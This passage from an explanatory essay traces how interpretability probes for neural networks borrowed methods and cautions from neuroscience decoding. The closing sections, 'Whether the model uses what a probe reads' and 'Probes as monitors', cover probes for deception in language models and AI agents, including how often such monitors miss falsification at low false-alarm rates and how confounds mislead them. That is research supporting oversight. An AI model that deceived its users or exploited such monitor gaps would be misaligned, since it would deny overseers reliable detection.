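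Adi and colleagues cite no work on brain decoding, and neither do Alain and Bengio in the 2018 revision of their paper. The closest predecessor that Alain and Bengio name is a 2011 machine learning paper in which Montavon and colleagues measured how easily a linear classifier could separate the categories at each layer of a network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang also trace the method's history only within machine learning. They start with linear classifiers on word vectors in 2015 and say that probes on deeper layers were "introduced independently" in language and vision the next year.

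Researchers may have known of brain decoding without citing it. But Alain and Bengio also justified linear classifiers differently from neuroscientists, who had argued that a linear classifier resembles a neuron reading its inputs. Alain and Bengio pointed out that the last layer of an image network is itself a linear classifier, so it is natural to ask how well each earlier layer would serve as its input. At least one group seems to have borrowed the method, and others probably reinvented it.

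By then, researchers were openly borrowing other methods from neuroscience to study artificial networks. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reviewed tools they could use, such as silencing units and comparing which inputs two networks treat as similar. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposed that neuroscientists try out their own methods, including decoders, on artificial networks, where they can check the conclusions.

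### Random labels

By 2019 probes were reaching very high accuracy on grammatical properties, and Hewitt and Liang asked how much of that accuracy was due to the probe itself. Their example was part-of-speech tagging, in which each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. A probe could do well by memorising each word's usual tag. Testing on held-out sentences offers little protection against this, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

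Hewitt and Liang measured this ability with a control task. They assigned every word in the vocabulary a tag at random, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

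and computed it for probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes perform almost identically on the real tags. The large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on the random tags as on the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The probe could have memorised the real tags, though this result doesn't show that it did. Shrinking the probe helped, but dropout, the most popular method of restraining probes, mostly did not.

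Measuring selectivity also reversed a ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and several earlier studies had found the same ordering. But the probe's selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the raw words, so a probe can more easily identify a word and recall its tag. Ranking layers by accuracy may therefore be as misleading as ranking V1 and MT+ by how well motion can be decoded from them.

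Kriegeskorte and colleagues used random numbers to expose circular analysis in neuroscience ten years before Hewitt and Liang's work. The precedents Hewitt and Liang cite are all from machine learning, including a 2017 finding that large networks can learn completely random labels, so the two fields seem to have arrived at the same warning independently.

Control tasks also drew objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that they bear little resemblance to language, since "love" always gets the same random tag, although it can be a noun or a verb. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that success on the control task comes from the probe alone. Accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the probes ran on a randomised network, so it depends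 on the activations too. Hewitt and Liang's earlier results also suggest this, because the same linear probe scores 71.2% on random tags at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at its second. Selectivity is probably safest for comparing different probes on one layer, where the activations are the same. It is still used, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline.

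### Properties the network does not need

A selective probe can still find information that the network never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by building training sets in which a property could not help with the task. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers trained some networks only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense gave no clue to the answer, and then probed for tense using separate sentences in both tenses.

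With one type of network, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs and 50% by chance. The results for singular and plural nouns were similar. The probe could not have been memorising words, because the words that carried the tense differed between its training and test sentences.

Most of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on large amounts of text. When the networks started from random word vectors, accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training. To test whether a network would pick up a useless property from its training data, Ravichander and colleagues created a task in which it had to determine whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter. They inserted a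 *c* into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, though less well in networks with fewer units, which suggests that networks with spare capacity keep information they don't need.

The decoder's dictum fails here too, and more clearly than in the brain, because the researchers controlled what the task required. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that accuracy should not be used to infer what a network relies on, and that failing to find a property can be more informative than finding it. The second point applies less to fMRI, where a failure may be due to the scanner's limits.

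### Removing a property

The obvious next step was to delete the property and see what happened. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property and then removed from the activations everything the probe was using. For a probe with a single list of weights *w*, scaled to length 1, this means replacing each list of activations *h* with

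*h* − (*w*ᵀ*h*)*w*

after which *w*ᵀ*h* is always zero and the probe has nothing to read. A second probe may still find the property along another direction, so they removed that as well, and continued until a new probe did hardly better than always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they passed the altered activations to the last step of BERT, which predicts the word. As a control, they removed the same number of directions at random.

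Before any removal, BERT gave the right word 94% of the time. (This is high because the word itself was visible in the input.)

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Accuracy of guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
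| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between how accurately a probe decoded a property and how important that property was for predicting words. A probe could find the start of a phrase quite well, but removing this information did not harm prediction at all, while removing part-of-speech information harmed it a lot. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase result is enough to show that a property can be decodable and still irrelevant to predicting words.

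The evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than the drop to 7.1% suggests. The procedure removed 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing random ones was almost as destructive. Removing a property can also remove others that correlate with it. To check for this, the researchers supplied the correct labels to the altered network and retrained its last step. This repaired the damage for parts of speech, but only partly for grammatical relations.

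The finding on phrase boundaries is also limited to the end of the network, and earlier layers may already have used the boundaries. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's original training, removing information about phrase boundaries did lower accuracy slightly, by about 1 point for starts and 1.5 for ends, compared with less than half a point for random removal.

Neuroscientists can disrupt a brain region to test whether it matters, but they cannot remove one property from a person's brain activity and leave the rest intact. Researchers studying artificial networks had a better way to test whether a system uses the information a classifier can decode from it, although neuroscientists were the first to warn that such information might go unused.

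### Choosing a probe for a purpose

In 2021 Hewitt joined Ivanova and Zaslavsky to bring the two literatures together. They argue that researchers face two choices, and that the purpose of the study should decide both. The first is direction. Nearly all probes of artificial networks had been decoders, although neuroscientists had long used encoding models as well. The second is expressivity, meaning how complicated a relationship the probe is able to learn. Ivanova and colleagues distinguish five goals:

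| Goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a property is predictable at all | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Compare two sets of properties as accounts of a layer | Preferably an encoding model | Can be unlimited, with care |
| Choose what to alter in a causal experiment | Either | No restriction in theory |
| Find out whether later layers could easily use a property | Decoder | Limited to what later layers can compute |
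| Discover how a layer organises a property | Either | Set by the hypothesis, and simpler is more interesting |

The second row applies the argument of Naselaris and colleagues. The sounds of words and the grammar of a sentence might be equally decodable from a layer, but if sounds explain much more of the layer's activity, the layer is closer to a sound processor. This comparison needs care because a richer set of properties has an unfair advantage. A list of every letter in a sentence would almost certainly predict activations better than a list of grammatical labels, but would reveal little about the network.

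For the third goal, Ivanova and colleagues cite amnesic probing, with a reservation. Removing part-of-speech information from an early layer may harm a network's performance even if the network does not process that information until several layers later, so the experiment shows that the information matters but not which layer processes it.

Their comments on the fourth goal challenge the usual defence of linear probes. Most steps from one layer to the next are nonlinear, so a linear probe poorly approximates what the next layer can do. Suppose, as in Kamitani and Tong's example of two voxels, that the property is whether two activations *x* and *y*, each 0 or 1, are equal. A linear probe cannot read this, but the next layer could contain one unit that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) and another that computes max(0, 1 − *x* − *y*). The first outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the second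 only when both are 0, so their sum is 1 when the inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. A linear probe would miss the property in one layer and read it perfectly in the next, although the network needed only one ordinary step to compute it.

Ivanova and colleagues consider linear probes a reasonable approximation in many cases, but they ask researchers to justify restricting probes to linear ones. They also mention a method that avoids choosing a restriction, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). It measures the length of the shortest message that could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the description of the probe or the examples needed to train it. The message is short when a property is easy to extract, but long for random tags, even if a probe eventually learns them, because each word's tag has to be learned separately.

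## Neuroimaging's corrections in language-model research, 2022 to 2026

Some language-model researchers have openly borrowed from neuroimaging. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed analysing patterns of activity across many units instead of single units or circuits. They likened their basic method to neuroimaging and called it linear artificial tomography. As in an fMRI experiment, researchers start by designing a stimulus and a task. To study how a model represents happiness, for example, they give it a range of texts and ask how much happiness each one contains. They record the activations at the end of each prompt, then fit a linear model to find the direction in which the activations change with the concept. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the linear model can be an ordinary probe or principal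 component analysis, which finds the main axis of variation without using labels.

A direction is a list with one number for each unit. Researchers use these numbers as the weights of a linear probe to read the concept. They also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it is running, which changes what it writes.

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) borrowed both methods and a framework from neuroscience. David Marr's framework distinguishes three levels of understanding a system: what it computes, which representations and steps it uses, and which physical parts carry them out. A cash register adds, for instance, but it may do so in decimal or binary, and with gears or silicon. For a language model that deceives, the framework separates what counts as lying from how the model represents the facts and an intention to mislead, and from which layers and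 units are involved. The researchers thought that interpretability research had concentrated on locating mechanisms and paid too little attention to what the behaviour is for.

The framework helps to sort questions. Neuroimaging's corrections to the interpretation of decoders have had more concrete effects.

### Reading and steering need different directions

Haufe and colleagues showed that mistaking a classifier's filter for the activation pattern produced misleading maps in neuroimaging. The same mistake can also produce a poor intervention in a language model.

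In their heartbeat example, where channel 2 records only the heartbeat, the best filter is (1, −1) and the activation pattern is (1, 0). Adding the filter to the activity to strengthen the signal raises channel 1, as intended, but also lowers channel 2, as if the heartbeat had weakened. The change to channel 2 does nothing to strengthen the signal, and anything that uses that channel now gets a false value. Adding the activation pattern instead changes only channel 1.

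Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the correction to image networks and credited neuroimaging for it. They studied concept activation vectors, directions that should point from images without a concept to images with it. Researchers usually take these directions from a classifier's weights. In one test, Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to some photographs of skin lesions and found the true direction by comparing activations for the same photograph with and without it. They ran similar tests on X-rays of hands and artificial pictures of birds. They computed the activation pattern as the difference between the two class means, which requires no training. At every convolutional layer of the network VGG16, this pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights were, although the weights separated the two sets of images better.

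The same distinction appears in Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They asked two language models each question twice, once with instructions to reason step by step and once with instructions to give only the answer. They then copied the activations from one point in the reasoning into the direct run and recorded whether it now produced the correct answer. They called the activations "recovering" if it did and "failed" if it did not, and trained linear probes to tell the two apart. The average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.)

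Mehrafarin and Konstas, citing Haufe and colleagues, compared three directions for each of 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and both models. They measured agreement between two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Comparison | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern and difference between class means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
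| Activation pattern and probe weights | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair of five retrained probes, activation patterns | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Least similar pair of five retrained probes, weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |

All the figures are medians. The 0.99 in the first row is expected, because the two directions are identical for linear discriminant analysis and these probes are similar. The figures for the weights are more informative. A cosine of 0.30 is an angle of about 73 degrees, so pushing the activations along the weights moves them only 30% as far along the activation pattern as an equally long push along the pattern itself.

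Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore built their steering directions from class means. For each question, they subtracted half the average of the failed activations from the average of the recovering ones, then rotated the direct run's activations to point in the resulting direction. Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% on Llama and from 52% to 86% on Qwen. The method is not yet a practical way to improve a model, because identifying the recovering activations requires knowing the right answer. A single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement. Their main comparison omits steering with the probe weights, so it does not show that the weights would have done worse.

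Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested that question on three language models. They constructed a series of directions

*w* ∝ (Σ + *λI*)⁻¹*d*

where *d* is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, *I* is the identity matrix and *λ* is a number they varied. When *λ* is small, the formula corrects strongly for shared noise and gives a filter. As *λ* grows, the correction fades and the direction approaches *d*. A harder push changes everything more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

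For both concepts they tested, truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading was nearer the filter end and the best direction for steering was nearer *d*. This held in all three models, and in 59 of 60 cases when they repeated the test at ten depths. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while *d* had 0.60 to 0.89. But steering towards truthfulness with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with *d*. As the heartbeat example would suggest, a simple calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best by counting only the part of each push that lay along *d*.

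The result for sentiment was less clear. The best probe steered about as well as *d*, and a direction between the two steered 27% to 56% better than *d*. Most of this advantage seems to come from finding the direction with one kind of text and testing it on another, since the advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when the texts matched. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that researchers should not reuse a probe for steering without checking how well it steers. They also cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which the difference between means had already steered better than a trained probe, as one would expect from Haufe's derivation.

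Steering with class means is not reliable either. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied it on 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. The effect varied between questions, and steering can push some answers the wrong way. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the two classes were well separated along the line between their means. Braun suggests that it fails when no single direction captures the behaviour, in which case choosing the activation pattern over the filter would not be enough.

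### Predicting activations from features

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) cite Ivanova and colleagues and apply encoding models to artificial networks for speech and text. They call this method an "encoding probe".

Ordinary probes cannot show whether a model devotes more of its activity to one property than to another. A probe of wav2vec2, a speech model from 2020, identified the speaker from the model's activations with 94.5% accuracy and the phone, or individual speech sound, with 70.3%. These figures are not directly comparable because the tasks differ in difficulty and chance level. Even after a correction for that, accuracy would measure how easily researchers can extract each property, not how much of the activity it accounts for.

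An encoding probe puts both properties on one scale. Shen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the activations from five sets of features: acoustics (such as pitch), phones, speaker identity, grammar and word meaning. Their error measure was unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the prediction misses. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction no better than guessing the average activations. They then removed one set of features, fitted the regression again and measured how much the unexplained variance rose.

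For example, suppose all the features together leave 0.40 of the variance unexplained. If this rises to 0.42 without speaker identity and to 0.55 without phones, then phones explain 0.15 of the variance that the other features can't, while speaker identity explains only 0.02. The same procedure handles correlated features, so in an encoding probe that already includes the words, part of speech counts only for the additional variance it explains.

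In the original wav2vec2, removing acoustics or phones left more variance unexplained than removing speaker identity did at every layer, despite the 94.5%. The contrast was sharpest in a version that Shen and colleagues had trained further to identify speakers. In its top layers, removing speaker identity raised the unexplained variance to nearly 1, while removing phones hardly changed it. An ordinary probe could still decode phones from those layers with fair accuracy.

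Grammar improved the predictions even when the regression included word meaning, in both wav2vec2 and BERT, although word meaning contributed more. This is evidence against the suspicion that probes for grammar only ever detect words.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings favour richer feature sets, the problem Ivanova and colleagues had pointed out. A later layer could also rely on a signal that accounts for very little of the variance, so a feature set's share of the variance does not measure its role in the model's behaviour. An encoding probe cannot detect such reliance because it observes the network without intervening.

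### Comparison with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the salmon that Bennett and colleagues scanned. In place of the fish, the paper uses an untrained BERT with random weights. A simple probe on this network's activations for 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews distinguished positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

The comparison with the salmon only partly fits. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so its active voxels were noise. A random network still receives the words of the review, and its random layers scramble this information without destroying all of it. A probe may therefore detect real traces of words like "awful", even though the network has computed nothing about sentiment. If so, the mistake is comparing the probe with chance, which credits the network with information that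 was already in its input.

The paper proposes comparing the trained network with many random copies of it. Researchers train a probe on each copy and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies on which the probe does at least as well) / (1 + number of copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If three copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

This test changed the results of three probing experiments. For sentiment, this time with 1,000 sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than chance, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained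 about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, and the trained network's final layers did significantly better than the random ones. The network therefore seems to build some information about location, but much less than a comparison with chance would suggest.

Random baselines for probes are older than this paper, which cites examples from 2018 and 2019. It calls passing the test "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations of a trained network may all fit the evidence. In its simplest example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off either unit, the output is still always correct, so the remaining unit seems to explain the network. The two resulting explanations are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one does not help. The researcher can rule out both by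 setting each unit to 1 in turn when the input is 0. The output becomes 1 each time, which an explanation involving only the other unit fails to predict.

Such experiments are possible because researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, set any unit to an exact value and rerun the same input. They can also make as many copies with randomly shuffled connections as they like, which nobody can do with a person's brain. The remaining difficulty is knowing which interventions to try. The units to change were obvious in the example, but in a large network they usually are not.

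### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe for truth in the language model Gemma 2 9B, which had been instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a set of 16,384. They ranked these features once by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how strongly a small change in each shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False".

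The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, although chance would have given about two. Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing features ranked highly in both flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. Removing the features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's own output the most.

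The 27% probably overstates the difference. Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, which gave those features an advantage. When the researchers chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the figures were 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for features that only the probe relied on and 1.0% for random ones. The ranking is the same, but some of the information the probe uses evidently affects the answer.

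Another of their results fits the distinction between filters and activation patterns. Removing the 16 features most aligned with the probe's weights flipped 6.1% of answers, but removing 16 features chosen by both alignment and how active they were flipped 17.6%. A feature can have a large weight but almost never be active, so removing it has little effect. Ranking features by weight alone therefore makes the same mistake as interpreting a filter as an activation pattern.

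### Probes as monitors

Someone who wants to catch a model deceiving its users may not care whether the model uses the information that a probe reads. They need reliable predictions, like the builder of a brain-computer interface in Haufe and colleagues' comparison, so a signal that always accompanies deception is enough.

In one test, *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of AI agents running on Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained linear probes on the second model's activations. These probes can detect signs of deception in the records, but not an intention inside the Gemini agents. The probe for falsification still had an AUROC of 0.979.

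This figure is impressive, but it doesn't show how many falsified records the probe misses when false alarms must be rare. At a threshold that flagged 2% of innocent turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the records containing falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. AUROC summarises performance over all thresholds, but a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms can use only the strictest. Even at 1%, an agent that takes 100 innocent turns would set off one false alarm on average.

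A monitor also has to work on data that differs from its training data, and accuracy on similar data is a poor guide to whether it will. Klein (2026) demonstrates this with a simple example in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Let *T* be the property of interest and *N* an irrelevant one, each either 0 or 1, and suppose that a probe's score is *T* + 0.5*N*. Examples with *T* = 1 score 1 or 1.5 and the others score 0 or 0.5, so the probe separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. A probe that depended only on *T* would have the same AUROC, but this probe's score also changes with *N*.

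Klein looked for this in probes trained to classify restaurant reviews by whether the customer liked the service. In 90% of the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews in which people had rewritten only the opinion of the food. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the rewriting moved the service score by 46% to 89% of the average gap between scores for good and bad service, depending on the probe, although these probes' AUROCs were all within 0.01 of the best.

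Todd and colleagues found this kind of confound in brain decoding, and it could affect a deception probe if most of the lies in its training data were about the same subject. When Klein trained the probes on reviews in which the two opinions were unrelated, the shift fell to between 2% and 28%. But balancing the data, like the regression that Todd and colleagues used, helps only with known confounds.
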